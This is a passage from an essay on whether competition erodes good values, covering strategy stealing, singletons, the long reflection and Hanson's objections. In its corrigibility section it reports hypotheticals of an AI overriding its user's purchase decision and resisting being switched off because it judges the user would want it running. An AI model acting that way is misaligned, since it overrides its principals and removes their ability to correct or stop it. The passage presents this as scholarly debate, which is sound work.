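The eleventh way Christiano says strategy stealing could fail is that people care about more than the long-run future. If humans hold 99% of resources but spend only a tenth of them on the future, they lose ground to an AI that spends everything it has on it. He expects this loss to happen only once.

Dai questioned whether it would happen only once, since people's values may not be consistent over time. Someone who sincerely intends, every year, to start saving the next year keeps falling further behind. An AI with a fixed goal wouldn't have this problem.

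Scruples can hurt a group more than present spending does because they can lower its growth rate. Suppose a group with 99% of all resources refuses some profitable practice and grows at 4% a year, while a rival with 1% accepts the practice and grows at 5%. The rival catches up after about 480 years. That is a very short time in a contest that may last for billions of years, so even a mild scruple could be decisive if growth continued long enough and the practice remained profitable.

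Christiano acknowledges in *The strategy-stealing assumption* that strong preferences about how to acquire resources probably break strategy stealing, unless the majority can agree to suppress those without such preferences. He doubts that the effect will be large, because he expects most of what people want in the short term to be compatible with defending themselves and gathering resources, though he isn't confident of this. His expectation seems reasonable for rules like "don't steal from your neighbours", which a prosperous society can follow without serious loss and even benefit from, but it is harder to judge for practices that nobody has invented yet.

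Dai suggested that the most efficient way for an AI to gain resources might be to run huge numbers of subroutines, small programs inside a larger one, that are capable of suffering. Humans who objected would have to use a less efficient method. Dai added that an AI might even cause the suffering deliberately, so that nobody with a conscience could copy its strategy. Christiano replied that it wasn't clear to him whether this was possible. One reason to doubt it is that if the suffering doesn't make the strategy more efficient, others can copy the strategy and leave the suffering out. If it does, the AI would have used that method anyway.

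A moral rule against striking first also puts an agent at a disadvantage. A reader of Christiano's essay imagined a duel between two cowboys with equally fast reactions, one of whom plans to copy whatever the other does. By the time he sees that the winning strategy is to shoot first, he has lost. As another commenter replied, strategy stealing doesn't require anyone to wait and imitate, so a cowboy can work out the winning strategy in advance. But a cowboy who knows he could shoot first is still at a disadvantage if he refuses to shoot a man who may have meant no harm.

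Dai gives a smaller example from his own life: he failed to "steal" the strategy of investing in AI companies. Whatever his reason, investors who believe that such companies endanger everyone face a modest version of the problem. They must choose between buying shares, which helps finance what they fear, and letting less worried people grow richer.

### Acting without asking

Carlsmith's unreflective agent never asks whether its strategy causes suffering. While the contest lasts, it has the same advantage as an agent that knows about the suffering and doesn't mind, and it also saves the time of asking. A reflective agent has to spend that time even when its strategy turns out to be harmless.

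Flexible influence gives limited protection here because it lets a group postpone deciding what its resources are for, but not which methods are acceptable. A group can build a factory before it knows what to do with the profits. But if the factory runs on programs that may be able to suffer, the group can't wait a century to decide whether running it is acceptable, because any suffering will already have happened. The group has to settle its moral uncertainty about means early or accept the risk, and a race to launch probes would leave little time to settle it.

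Copying a rival can also destroy things that later turn out to matter. Dai raised the case of an AI that uses up resources valuable for human goals to obtain resources valuable for its own. Humans who copied it might work out what they wanted only after the necessary materials were gone. He then withdrew the objection because Christiano had described his approach as interim, to be replaced within perhaps a thousand years and before anyone had access to most of the universe's resources. That timeline mostly resolves the concern for distant stars, but a thousand years of unreflective competition could still use up much that is irreplaceable on Earth.

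### Respecting the user's mistakes

Some people hope to make AI safer by making it corrigible, meaning it lets its users correct it or switch it off. This is also a form of caution, since it protects users if the AI has misunderstood what they want. In a 2019 comment on *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Dai argued that corrigibility would be a serious handicap in a competition.

He reasoned that human users make many mistakes that an ideal strategist would not. An AI that defers to those mistakes will do much worse than one that correctly understands its user's real goals and pursues them with superhuman skill. The gap will be wider if rival AI systems are looking for human errors to exploit. Suppose a user refuses to buy a remote launch site because it looks overpriced, but their AI can see that the site will be decisive in fifty years. The AI must either let the user lose the site or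 buy it against the user's wishes, which would mean the user is no longer in charge.

Christiano answered this as he answered the chess comparison. He said the AI should serve what its user would want on reflection, including the user's preferences about the near future. He thought a request like "keep me in control" made sense only if read this way, because users often can't tell whether they are in control. The AI would also learn how to value resources from an even more capable system, which knew everything a rival's AI knew about which resources would be useful. The AI would presumably explain why the launch site was worth the money, and buy it if the user would have agreed after hearing the whole case.

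Dai wasn't satisfied, because Christiano's earlier writing had described AI systems with much narrower aims, such as arranging an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. He suspected Christiano of relying on narrow preferences to argue that the design was safe and on broad ones to argue that it was competitive. Christiano answered that the narrow aims belonged to a step in training, not to the finished system, though he admitted that one of his older essays had used the terms confusingly.

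Dai then asked about the off switch. If the AI believes that its user would, on reflection, want it to keep running, it will resist the user's attempt to turn it off, and that belief may be wrong. Christiano accepted that an AI built to serve people's reflective preferences might not always be corrigible. He suggested that people might want to enforce corrigibility in all cases for robustness, even where they wouldn't prefer it on reflection.

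That seems sensible, but it concedes part of Dai's point. A switch that always works will sometimes stop an AI that was right, and a rival without a switch avoids those losses. The size of the handicap depends on how often users would overrule a good plan and how much they would lose each time, and neither man estimated it. A corrigible AI could be nearly as competitive as any other if users rarely intervened, and mostly in small matters, but Dai would be right if they had to approve every important move in a fast contest.

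In the same exchange, Christiano added a failure that he thought probably belonged on his list. Even if researchers understand alignment, some people may not bother with it and may give their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time. Haste then changes who controls the future, but the hasty people are among the losers. Their influence passes to the AI, whose values gain a larger share of control than if those people had stayed out of the competition.

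### Choosing the rival

In each of these arguments, as in Carlsmith's own examples, the cautious agent faces an opponent with the right values to beat it, so the strength of the arguments depends on whether such opponents are likely to exist.

In Dai's game, B is quite an ordinary opponent. It wants to win and gets nothing if both players lose, so it isn't indifferent to ruin. It only has to regard A's victory as worthless, as a paperclip maximiser would regard almost anyone's. A is more unusual, because to surrender at Dai's odds it has to value B's victory at more than 60% of its own. Humans wouldn't value a universe of paperclips anywhere near that highly, so against a paperclip maximiser they would press the button themselves. The game fits a contest between tolerant people and fanatics much better. Fanatics might see no value in a world run by anyone else, while tolerant people might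 see a good deal in a world run by fanatics, since it would still have families, music and happy children.

Bad values can also bring handicaps. Christiano notes that humans depend on ecosystems an AI could threaten, but that machines depend on complicated infrastructure that may be just as vulnerable. Carlsmith doubts that there is a single scale of competitiveness, since whether a shark beats a gorilla depends on whether they fight in water or on land. This gives him some hope, because whatever process produces real competitors will try only some of the possible values, and may never try the ones that would let an agent defeat good agents.

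He is less reassured about scruples. Whoever the rival is, good agents may have to be very ruthless to match the most competitive strategies, and many would refuse. But refusing also has an advantage, because an agent known to gamble with everyone's survival gives all the others a reason to combine against it, including those who don't care which side wins. In Dai's game, a third player who stood to lose everything if the button failed would want to take it away from B, but would have no reason to oppose an A that was willing to leave the button alone.

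## The view that the best futures need limits on competition

A third player who took the button away from B would be limiting the competition between A and B. Some writers think that a good long-run future needs limits of this kind, and that they would have to bind everyone. Their argument has four steps:

1. Some of the things that make a future good use up resources that their owner could have spent on growth.
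2. If nothing restrains competition, agents that do without these things gain on agents that keep them.
3. Good agents can copy their rivals, but copying doesn't fully solve the problem.
4. So anyone who wants to keep the good things has to limit the competition itself.

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom made an early version of this argument, without the third step. He argued against what he called the Panglossian view, that evolution will keep producing good outcomes because it has already produced minds, language and prosperity. He thought this record was weak evidence, because even if life died out on 99.9% of planets before anyone could wonder about its prospects, everyone who did wonder would live on a planet where things had gone well. And even if progress was almost inevitable until now, the conditions that produced it may not last.

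### Outsourced minds and endless work

Bostrom describes two ways in which life could become more complex and productive while losing everything we care about. In the first, people upload their minds to computers and can then split them into modules that connect with modules from other minds. An upload that hires a specialist module for arithmetic gets its accounts done more cheaply than one that does its own. The same is true of finding the right words, and eventually of deciding how to live. Uploads that insist on doing these things themselves gradually lose ground. In the end there may be only modules trading with one another, in combinations that aren't conscious. Bostrom doesn't mind machines replacing biological humans, but in this world nobody would benefit from the wealth.

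In the second scenario the workers are conscious, but they have no time for humour, love, games or art. The fittest agents do nothing but repetitive work, "improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". Bostrom claims only that we have no strong reason to rule out either outcome.

In his view, present-day life is a poor guide because humans aren't adapted to the modern world. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate all the sperm he could, but hardly any men want to. Average incomes have risen because economies have grown faster than populations, but uploads could copy themselves almost instantly. If their number doubled every week, it would grow about 4.5 quadrillion-fold in a year. No economy could keep up, even if civilisation expanded in all directions at the speed of light, and average income would fall until uploads could no longer afford to copy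 themselves so often.

Art and play might survive as signals. A peacock's tail shows that its owner is fit enough to grow one, and a good joke may show off a good mind. Bostrom is sceptical, partly because many such displays serve to attract mates, which uploads may not need. Advanced minds could also prove their qualities with fewer resources by letting an auditor inspect them, much as lenders today rely on bank statements rather than on whether a borrower wears a Rolex. Some signals also have no value in themselves, as when rival Kwakiutl chiefs publicly destroyed huge amounts of wealth at potlatch ceremonies.

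Carlsmith is less sure that fierce competition would leave nothing of value. Any mind that can model itself may be conscious, and even locusts would probably need such minds to build spaceships and solve new problems. The second step of the argument applies only to good things that don't help an agent compete, and nobody knows how many of those there are. But Carlsmith thinks we shouldn't simply let competition run unrestrained, because it is plausible enough that this would end very badly.

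### What copying leaves out

Bostrom assumes that "eudaemonic" agents, his term for those that keep consciousness and worthwhile interests, are less efficient than agents that maximise their own spread. Strategy stealing is a reason to doubt this. Shulman's Eudaimonians, for example, expand as fast as the Locusts and only later start creating happy lives.

Bostrom notes that some eudaemonic agents might survive a long struggle only by losing their inclinations or permanently suppressing them. Suppose an upload gives up music because musicians fall behind in the competition. It will have lost very little if the contest ends after a million years and it still wants to take up music again. But if the contest never ends, it will never return to music, even though it copied its rivals perfectly.

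So copying works only if it eventually becomes safe to stop. Shulman expects the race for territory to end once the accessible universe is full. Carlsmith points out that competition may continue even then, because settled galaxies might still be hard to defend. Locusts that enjoy building weapons would have no interest in a treaty, so they could force everyone else to keep arming.

Eudaemonic agents can also be outcompeted without losing anything they own. Bostrom imagines them surviving indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while their share of the world's wealth keeps shrinking. He considers this a disaster too, because their rivals would use up space, sunlight and matter that could have served better purposes. But if a eudaemonic community keeps one galaxy while its rivals take a billion, someone who wanted only one good galaxy would be satisfied, while someone who wanted as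 many happy lives as possible would have lost almost all of what they hoped for.

### Changing which agents do best

Bostrom sees two possible remedies. People could stop dangerous kinds of agents from arising, or they could change the conditions of competition so that eudaemonic agents do well.

He thinks the first would not work by itself. Error-correcting codes could make copying almost perfectly reliable, but new kinds of agents might still arise when uploads combine modules, enhance themselves, learn or pick up new ideas. Preventing all of this might require a completely static society. It would also come too late, since some people alive today would happily give up leisure and make many copies of themselves if they could.

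The second remedy changes the fitness function, which relates an agent's traits to how successfully it spreads. Laws and customs already affect this function. Bostrom prefers taxes and subsidies to a ban on outsourcing, because outsourcing is often useful. Suppose firms run by mindless modules grow at 5% a year, and eudaemonic communities with the same total wealth grow at 3%. If a government takes 1% of the firms' wealth each year and gives it to the communities, both will grow at 4%. The firms can stay in business, and may benefit the communities by making the economy larger.

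Bostrom gives three reasons why good lives might need subsidies even though people who value them could pay for them. Powerful fitness-maximisers might steal from others or influence governments in their own favour. Eudaemonic agents might change their values, or have descendants who don't share them. And the survival of good lives into the far future is a public good. A million people may want it, but each knows that one contribution will make almost no difference, so they spend the money on something else.

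### Why Bostrom wants a singleton

A single country could introduce this tax, but it would then have to compete with countries that hadn't. Suppose two countries start equally rich. One has the tax and grows at 4% a year, while the other lets mindless firms take over and grows at 5%. After a century the second country is 2.6 times as rich as the first, and after a thousand years it is about 14,000 times as rich. The tax has replaced selection among firms within one country with selection among countries. The first country might foresee this and repeal its tax long before it was in danger.

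Bostrom concludes that only a singleton, a world order with one independent decision-making power at the highest level, could control evolution. A singleton has no outside competitors to punish it for putting other things ahead of growth. He thinks one might emerge anyway from a war between shifting alliances, if advanced agents could bind themselves permanently to the winning side. Some eudaemonic agents might be on that side and remain under its protection permanently. He would prefer a singleton to form without such a war.

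In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), Bostrom uses the term "singleton" to cover much more than world government. A singleton must be able to prevent threats to its own supremacy and to control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A government of the whole Earth wouldn't qualify if there were independent space colonies within reach. A superintelligent machine could qualify even if it only guaranteed security and people hardly noticed it. So could a world in which all advanced cultures shared the same basic values.

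Bostrom's most unusual example of a singleton is a moral code that enforces itself. Suppose the code requires traders to favour others who follow it. Once enough traders have joined, outsiders lose so much business that joining is in their interest too. If everyone adopted the code, and it was specific enough about how to act, Bostrom would call the result a singleton.

This broad definition makes Bostrom's conclusion easier to accept but less informative. Almost any arrangement that reliably solved global coordination problems would count as a singleton, so the conclusion comes close to saying that controlling evolution requires global coordination. The arrangements also differ greatly in other ways. A world dictatorship would also be a singleton, and Bostrom warns that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it.

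### Making everyone wait

Bostrom's limits are meant to protect agents that want to live well while they compete, but reflective agents need time. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed a long reflection, a period in which humanity, safe from catastrophe, works out its values before taking irreversible steps. In *Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill treats this as one possible form of "viatopia", a state from which society can guide itself towards a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. In viatopia, existential risk would be very low, many moral views could flourish, and people would make major decisions thoughtfully.

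A long reflection works only if nobody can gain by acting first. If ten powers agreed to leave other stars alone for a thousand years and one sent out probes after fifty, it might own everything worth having by the time the other nine had decided what to do. Any power that suspected another of planning this would have a reason to launch first.

The same problem could arise within the solar system. MacAskill's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests that a country could turn a temporary technological lead into a permanent advantage by grabbing unclaimed resources there. It might gain a billion times as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun, and could then outgrow its rivals without fighting them. MacAskill considers delaying large-scale extraction or settlement in space to keep humanity's options open.

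Acting first would be an even greater advantage if territory in space were easy to defend. *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, from the research organisation Forethought, points out that the first owners of star systems could then, in principle, keep them indefinitely. Some might sell their systems or give them away, but the initial allocation would still strongly affect the final one. Easy defence would therefore protect a reflective group that had already claimed its stars, but be disastrous for one that had waited. If the powers agreed on how to divide the stars, and could enforce the agreement against anyone who left early, they would no longer have this reason to hurry.

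Competition could also prevent a future that nearly everyone wanted. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that even if most people came to share the correct moral view and wanted to act on it, they might still fail to bring about a very good future. Evolutionary forces, rather than deliberate choices, might determine what happened, or early lock-in might have made such a future impossible before the decisive choices were made.

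Moorhouse and MacAskill also think competition could help. Like Christiano, they think it may favour patience, and altruistic people may save more and have more children. But patient people can also be selfish or badly mistaken, and the process might not have time to work. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, another of MacAskill's essays, argues that several events with extremely lasting effects are fairly likely within our lifetimes, including a global concentration of power, widespread settlement of space and the design of new kinds of beings. Delaying these events would give patient people longer to gain influence and reflective people longer to think.

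### What Carlsmith would limit

Carlsmith expects coordination to prevent much of the waste that competition causes. But he thinks the strategy-stealing assumption may well be false in important ways, and that coordination won't solve the problem of locusts. He therefore concludes that the best futures would require constraining competition a good deal, at least when it involves locust-like values.

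If such agents would otherwise arise and win, someone has to prevent their creation or keep them too weak to matter. Carlsmith's examples include a ban on creating agents with locust-like values, and enforced limits on space colonisation, reproduction, technological progress and military build-up.

He presents these as frightening options. They remind him of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. Whether a limit is desirable depends partly on how bad the competitive world would be, and partly on what trying to impose the limit would actually produce, which may be much worse than what its supporters intended.

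### Whether humanity could choose

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi examines what would prevent competition from determining how the world develops. He calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen, whether or not the result is bad.

His historical example is the rise of agriculture. Farmers got more food from the same land than hunter-gatherers did, so their societies grew larger and tended to win when the two fought over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the people they displaced. If people had been able to choose, most would probably have rejected this outcome.

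Assadi identifies three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future:

- A world government could ban practices that bring a competitive advantage but have unwanted effects.
- Independent groups could coordinate without a government over them. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey agreed to limit licences and rotate fishing spots, and they enforced the rules themselves.
- Defence could become so much easier than attack that groups could safely ignore their competitors. Some hunter-gatherers on remote islands were in this position before farmers had ships that could reach them.

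If an evolutionary future is unavoidable without at least one of these, its probability is at least the chance that all three fail:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Assadi gives no numbers of his own. If each probability on the right is 50%, the minimum is 12.5%, and if each is 20%, it falls to 0.8%, so being fairly confident about each condition lowers the minimum a lot. But the second and third probabilities are conditional on the earlier failures, and other kinds of coordination may also be difficult in a world that couldn't form a government when it badly needed one. The true probability could also be well above the minimum, because a world government might exist and still fail to control competition.

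The third condition is a problem for Bostrom's claim that a singleton is necessary. If defence were strong enough, a hundred independent societies could each live as they liked, free of competitive pressure, even if nobody governed them all or limited competition.

### What control would require

Any body that limited competition would have to keep doing so for an extremely long time. Assadi notes that a world government that lasted a million years would rule for only a tiny fraction of the time left before the Earth can no longer support life. Such a body would also need to know a great deal about the long-run effects of its rules. A tax on mindless firms, for instance, might favour a new kind of agent that nobody had thought to tax.

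Selection would also continue inside the controlling body. The offices best at winning budgets might grow fastest, whether or not they served the public. The people or machines running a singleton might also come to value power for its own sake, as Carlsmith suspects competitors do. If the controlling body tried to prevent this by forbidding all change, it would also end learning and exploration.

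Distance would also make it harder for a singleton to keep its colonies from defecting. Bostrom suggests that a singleton could give all its colonists a fundamental desire to obey its basic laws and to pass that desire on to their descendants. As technology improved, it would check the colonists more strictly, so that the chance of defection approached zero. It could put off widespread settlement until it knew how to do this. The checks would have to be extremely reliable, though. If each of a billion colonies had a one-in-a-billion chance of defecting, the chance of at least one defection would be about 63%. A singleton might survive a defection if the neighbouring colonies could contain the defector, which would depend on the balance between attack and defence.

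Assadi thinks advanced AI could make lasting control more feasible than ever. AI systems that make decisions and enforce laws need not age or die, and people might be able to reset them to an earlier state if their goals changed. For most of history, the technology to solve global coordination problems didn't exist, so past failures are only limited evidence that future attempts would fail.

Recent successes may be misleading too. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, which Assadi considers a competitive disadvantage, yet they have not lost out to countries that don't. He suggests that technology may be changing too fast for selection to act on such practices, but that selection could do so if progress slows. He also doubts that efforts to prevent an evolutionary future would achieve much, because the more reason we have to think that competition shapes history,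 the less we have to trust in our own decisions.

### Narrow limits and general ones

Narrower limits reduce these difficulties. An audience member suggested to Carlsmith that people could rule out locusts and let all other values compete. Carlsmith agreed that this would help if only a narrow range of values were dangerous, but he first wanted to check the other ways strategy stealing could fail. Bostrom also sees a place for narrow bans, such as laws against building powerful AI systems with goals hostile to human values, though he wouldn't rely on them alone.

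A ban on locusts would do little to protect cautious agents from rivals that are merely careless, because such rivals can arise without anyone intending it. Limits on particular acts are more useful. For example, a rule against launching probes before an agreed date covers both locusts and careless agents, and inspectors can probably tell whether a fleet has left more easily than they can determine what its owner ultimately wants.

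People might also try to limit threats. Suppose one group doesn't care about animals and threatens to mistreat huge numbers of them unless another group hands over its resources. According to Moorhouse and MacAskill, many moral views imply that the future could lose most of its value even if people used only a small fraction of all resources carrying out such threats. They think we should try hard to prevent this, even if that takes some sacrifice. But they aren't sure that everyone would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented it, or that such a system would last.

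General limits, such as caps on growth, reproduction or technology, don't require anyone to identify the dangerous agents or acts beforehand, so they would restrain even a kind of agent that no one had foreseen. But they would also restrain all the harmless agents, and the stricter the limits, the more a group could gain by secretly ignoring them.

Even a narrow limit may take a lot of power to enforce. Bostrom says that a singleton could leave its inhabitants mostly free to experiment, because it could intervene later if something went wrong. To do that, it would have to notice the danger in time and still be stronger than whatever the experiments had produced. Even if it forbade only the creation of locusts, it would have to watch every place where someone might create one.

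## The view that limits on competition would do more harm than good

Bostrom wants a singleton partly because of a model by Robin Hanson, which predicts that without one, competitors will use up the resources they are racing to claim. Hanson, however, has long worried about how a body powerful enough to stop the race would use that power. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he writes that a world government seems likely eventually, because humans are so eager to decide their future collectively. He fears that it might decay, destroy civilisation through its decisions, or forbid anyone to travel to other stars.

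### A reflection that might never end

Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, attacked the proposal that humanity should work out its values before doing anything irreversible. Supporters have suggested that this might take from a few centuries to a million years. Hanson replied that irreversible change is quite ordinary, because many people's small choices are correlated and can add up within a few decades to something that could be undone only at enormous cost. For example, so many people bought cars that the world's cities were rebuilt around them without anyone deciding on it, and going back would now mean moving homes, shops and workplaces.

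Preventing all such changes for centuries would require much stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic. Ord hoped that a bare minimum of binding international rules could keep humanity safe. If Hanson is right, such rules might be enough for safety, but the reflection meant to follow would require a full world government.

In *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*, Hanson adds that this government would change people's values just by keeping everything else the same. People would get used to a static world of debate, and many would come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever. Suppose a hundred groups vote once a century on whether to end it, the vote must be unanimous, and each group has a 95% chance of voting yes. Each vote would have about a 0.6% chance of passing, so the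 reflection would last about 17,000 years on average. If growing attachment to that world lowered each group's chance of voting yes to 90%, the average would rise to nearly 4 million years.

Under a different voting rule, the reflection would end after 500 years unless a large majority renewed it, so a small group could no longer prolong it. But it might then end before people had worked anything out, and whoever ran it might find a reason to change the rule.

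The reflection might also be done badly. In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, which Hanson quotes, Felix Stocker doubts that people could solve moral philosophy in a vacuum. He also asks why anyone who had sustained such a project for 10,000 years would want to stop. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* raises the worry that restricting physical progress could undermine people's rationality and their capacity for moral progress. Much of what people know about good societies comes from trying several kinds, and a world that permitted only discussion would lose that source of evidence.

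Supporters can answer that a reflective society could forbid only changes that are irreversible in principle and allow those that are merely hard to reverse. Hanson has replied that if a change counts as reversible however hard it is to undo, it isn't clear that anything short of total extinction is irreversible. He has a point about most changes on Earth, but launching self-replicating probes seems different, because nobody could catch them. Hanson allows that slowing change in a few areas for a limited time might be possible, and a temporary ban on launches could be one such limit. His argument is therefore much stronger against a general freeze on change than against a narrow rule.

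The disagreement is also partly about values. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* describes an economy run by computer copies of human minds, which work very hard and compete fiercely. Many people find this future horrifying. Hanson says it contains a great deal he values, probably more than today's world does, and that he would prefer it, even without constraints, to a period of reflection that never ended. Someone could accept all his predictions about politics and still disagree with these value judgments.

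### Rulers without rivals

In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson asks which kinds of system improve with age and which decay. Life on Earth as a whole seems to accumulate innovations, and so do industries with many different firms. But individual organisms decline and die, old firms grow more slowly than young ones, and empires rise and fall. Hanson later added to his list *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), in which Marten Scheffer and colleagues found signs of decay in premodern states.

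His clearest example is software. Programmers add features and adapt a program to new machines, usually haphazardly, so parts that were once separate come to depend on one another. Each change then requires more changes elsewhere, until the program becomes too hard to modify and someone writes a new one from scratch. Legal systems seem to grow more tangled in the same way, though rulers occasionally simplify them, as the Roman emperor Justinian did.

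Hanson suspects that a world government would be more like an old program than a competitive industry, but he presents this as a question. The comparison is imperfect, because others can replace old programs and firms when they decay. A decaying world government might collapse, and competition would then return, perhaps violently. Or it might be too weak to govern well but still strong enough to suppress every alternative. Hanson notes that without outside competitors, governments are freer to entrench themselves, suppress dissent and let internal factions fight over the spoils.

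Bostrom concedes much of this. When one state among many stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system, competitors may overtake it, other states may intervene, and some of its people can leave. Technologies developed elsewhere may reach it eventually, and its citizens can point to a more successful neighbour when they demand reform. None of these remedies would be available under a bad singleton. Bostrom adds that some singletons would need expensive extra layers of bureaucracy, and that creating one by force could be very dangerous if other powers were strong enough to resist. A singleton with good enough surveillance and mind control might also last forever.

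He doesn't accept that every singleton would be rigid and unimaginative, as large human bureaucracies often are. A superintelligent machine might have neither fault. A good singleton could also maintain different societies within its borders, so that people could move between them and compare them. This would preserve some of the benefits of competition, but only for as long as the singleton chose to preserve them, because no outside power could make it learn from a society that made it look bad.

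### The danger of governing well

Hanson has since come to worry about competent world governments as well as decaying ones. The worry comes from futarchy, a system he invented in which people vote on goals and betting markets identify the policies most likely to achieve them. If it works as well as he hopes, governments could manage far more of life, perhaps worldwide. A world futarchy might then pursue the wrong goal very effectively. Hanson imagines one whose goal is to last as long as possible while keeping its residents happy. It might prevent any rival from arising while the population shrank comfortably towards extinction.

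Hanson expects the population to shrink because of what he calls cultural drift. In his account, the world once had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures. Those with harmful customs tended to shrink or disappear, so the customs disappeared too. Nation states merged these cultures into a few hundred, and a single global elite culture has since absorbed most of the rest. Cultures now rarely die because of peace and wealth, while activists keep changing their customs for reasons unrelated to survival. Innovation continues, but little removes harmful changes except differences in birth rates, which take centuries to have much effect.

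In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, Hanson suggests that past societies may have competed so much partly because their governments were too weak to manage without competition. Stronger governments would let some societies adapt much faster and others decline much faster. He expects this to be good for adaptation in the long run, though perhaps after a painful transition. But this benefit requires several societies with different goals, so that the successful ones can replace the others. A single world government would have only one set of goals, and no other society could replace it.

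Hanson still holds this general view. In his October 2026 post *Directed Culture Trials*, he warned that civilisations may keep rising and falling indefinitely unless people find something other than mass death and fragmentation to drive adaptation. He does not oppose strong government in itself. He thinks futarchy might be the most promising cure for cultural drift, and that a large futarchy with the right long-term goal might get humanity to the stars.

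This argument's weakness is that Hanson uses "adaptive" in the biological sense, for whatever helps a society survive and spread. Bostrom's mindless firms would be extremely adaptive in this sense. Hanson's argument is therefore a good reason to keep competition going if the fear is extinction, but it is much less reassuring to anyone who fears that the survivors will have nothing worth preserving.

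### Comparing what people would actually get

Carlsmith is uneasy about limits for reasons similar to Hanson's. He thinks people who call for control usually picture their favourite version of it, when they might get totalitarian rule, incompetence, or something like an old guild that keeps newcomers out and does its work badly. He also wants moral progress to continue, and much of that progress has come from people trying different things and copying what worked. He therefore rejects any arrangement that would fix present human values in place.

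Even if ideal limits on competition would be better than none, trying to impose them could make the future worse on average. Suppose we score futures from 0 to 100, with ideal limits scoring 90 and unrestrained competition scoring 50. If an attempt to impose limits has a 25% chance of producing the ideal version, a 50% chance of producing a stagnant version that scores 40, and a 25% chance of producing a tyranny that scores 0, its average score is 42.5, so leaving competition alone would be better.

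Supporters of limits can correct the other side's estimate in the same way. The score of 50 for unrestrained competition might assume that everyone respects property and nobody starts a war. If that outcome is only 50% likely and the alternative is a violent world worth 10, unrestrained competition is worth 30 on average, and trying to limit it is the better choice after all. These scores are invented, but they illustrate why neither side can win the argument by comparing its own ideal with the other side's likely failures.

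One reader of Carlsmith's talk estimated that leaving locusts unrestrained would lose only about 20% of the future's value, because whoever reached distant resources first could probably defend them easily. If that is right, a system of limits with even a one-in-four risk of permanent, worthless tyranny would lose more value in expectation than it saved. The estimate assumes that whatever locusts took would be worthless, so the case against limits would be stronger if a locust world had some value.

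### What a highly competitive world might contain

Carlsmith returned to this possibility in November 2025 with Fin Moorhouse, in the ForeCast episode *Consciousness and Competition (with Joe Carlsmith)*. He pointed out that real locusts compete poorly in the long run, since they eat whatever is in front of them and make no plans. A cancer kills its host and dies with it, and neither locusts nor cancers can build a spaceship. An agent that could take over galaxies against serious opposition would probably need a deep understanding of the universe and superb technology. Moorhouse added that it would probably also need complicated industry, with factories that make parts for other factories, so its territory might be dull but would have more structure than "grey goo".

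An audience member at Carlsmith's earlier talk raised an exception, suggesting that a superintelligence could release a simple, self-spreading blight in each galaxy it reached. Carlsmith agreed that this was possible, since viruses kill people without being intelligent. But a blight would need a way to deal with intelligent rivals and new problems, and he expects intelligence to matter more as competition increases.

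He doesn't find complicated machinery very comforting in itself. He would rather know what kind of minds were in charge and whether their lives had any value. More generally, he worries that a process that selects strongly for one thing tends to lose whatever was only correlated with it. Breeders who select hens for laying many eggs will favour healthy hens at first, because sick ones lay few. Once all the hens are healthy, the breeders may start to favour those that put calcium into eggshells at the expense of their own bones.

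Consciousness may be the most hopeful case. If every mind that can model itself is conscious, which Carlsmith thinks is possible, competition could not remove consciousness without removing an ability that competitors need. If consciousness is something that human minds happen to have and other efficient minds could do without, he expects competition to remove it. In the same way, a demanding firm allows only as much holiday as keeps its staff productive, and would allow none if it could employ minds that never needed rest.

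Carlsmith is more doubtful about pleasure. It might consist partly in agents getting what they want, and a competitive world would still contain agents with wants, but he is less sure of this link. Some people hope that beauty will survive because efficient designs are often elegant, as a gazelle is. He replies that missiles aren't that beautiful and factories are only all right.

Cooperation is more obviously useful, because agents that keep their promises can trade and form alliances, so competition might favour something like friendship. But this gives them a reason to be kind only to those who can help or harm them. Carlsmith notes that people aren't always nice to the weak, and concern for the weak is among the things he most wants to preserve. On many moral views, kindness matters most when it is shown to the weak, but kindness that depended on the other party's usefulness would not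 extend to them.

A competitive world might also stay diverse. Carlsmith suggests it could resemble an ecosystem, with agents constantly adopting new strategies, rather than a universe filled with copies of one design. This is more likely if strategies beat one another in a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors, because then no strategy can win permanently. But if one strategy were best almost everywhere, competition would make everyone alike. Even a diverse world could have little value if its inhabitants differed only in how they fought.

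An audience member suggested that such a world might contain good things that nobody has yet thought of. Carlsmith answered that specific things don't usually arise by accident, so there would have to be some reason why power and these unknown goods went together.

Moorhouse asked whether very intelligent agents might discover what is truly good and pursue it. Carlsmith thought this would help less than people expect, even if some moral truths motivate whoever understands them. If caring less about those truths gave an agent any advantage, enough selection would favour agents that cared less. He compared this to an imaginary branch of mathematics in which being wrong made people more powerful. General intelligence would push people towards the right answers, but strong selection might still produce minds that were brilliant in every other subject and mistaken, or weak-willed, about that one.

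Moorhouse then suggested that, once it had seized every star, the eventual winner could relax and reflect on what was good. Carlsmith replied that this depends on when competition ends. If the winner still cared about goodness by then, it might act on it, but selection might already have removed that concern.

Carlsmith compares a locust world to nature as it is now, which some people are enthusiastic about and others are not. A locust world would still contain war. He thinks it might be acceptable, but he wouldn't risk leaving competition unrestrained.

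### The argument from markets

Another audience member objected that Carlsmith had described competition as eroding goodness, when in markets it rewards people for serving others. A baker who wants more customers has to make better bread. On this view, AI systems will spread in the same way, because people will buy the ones they find useful.

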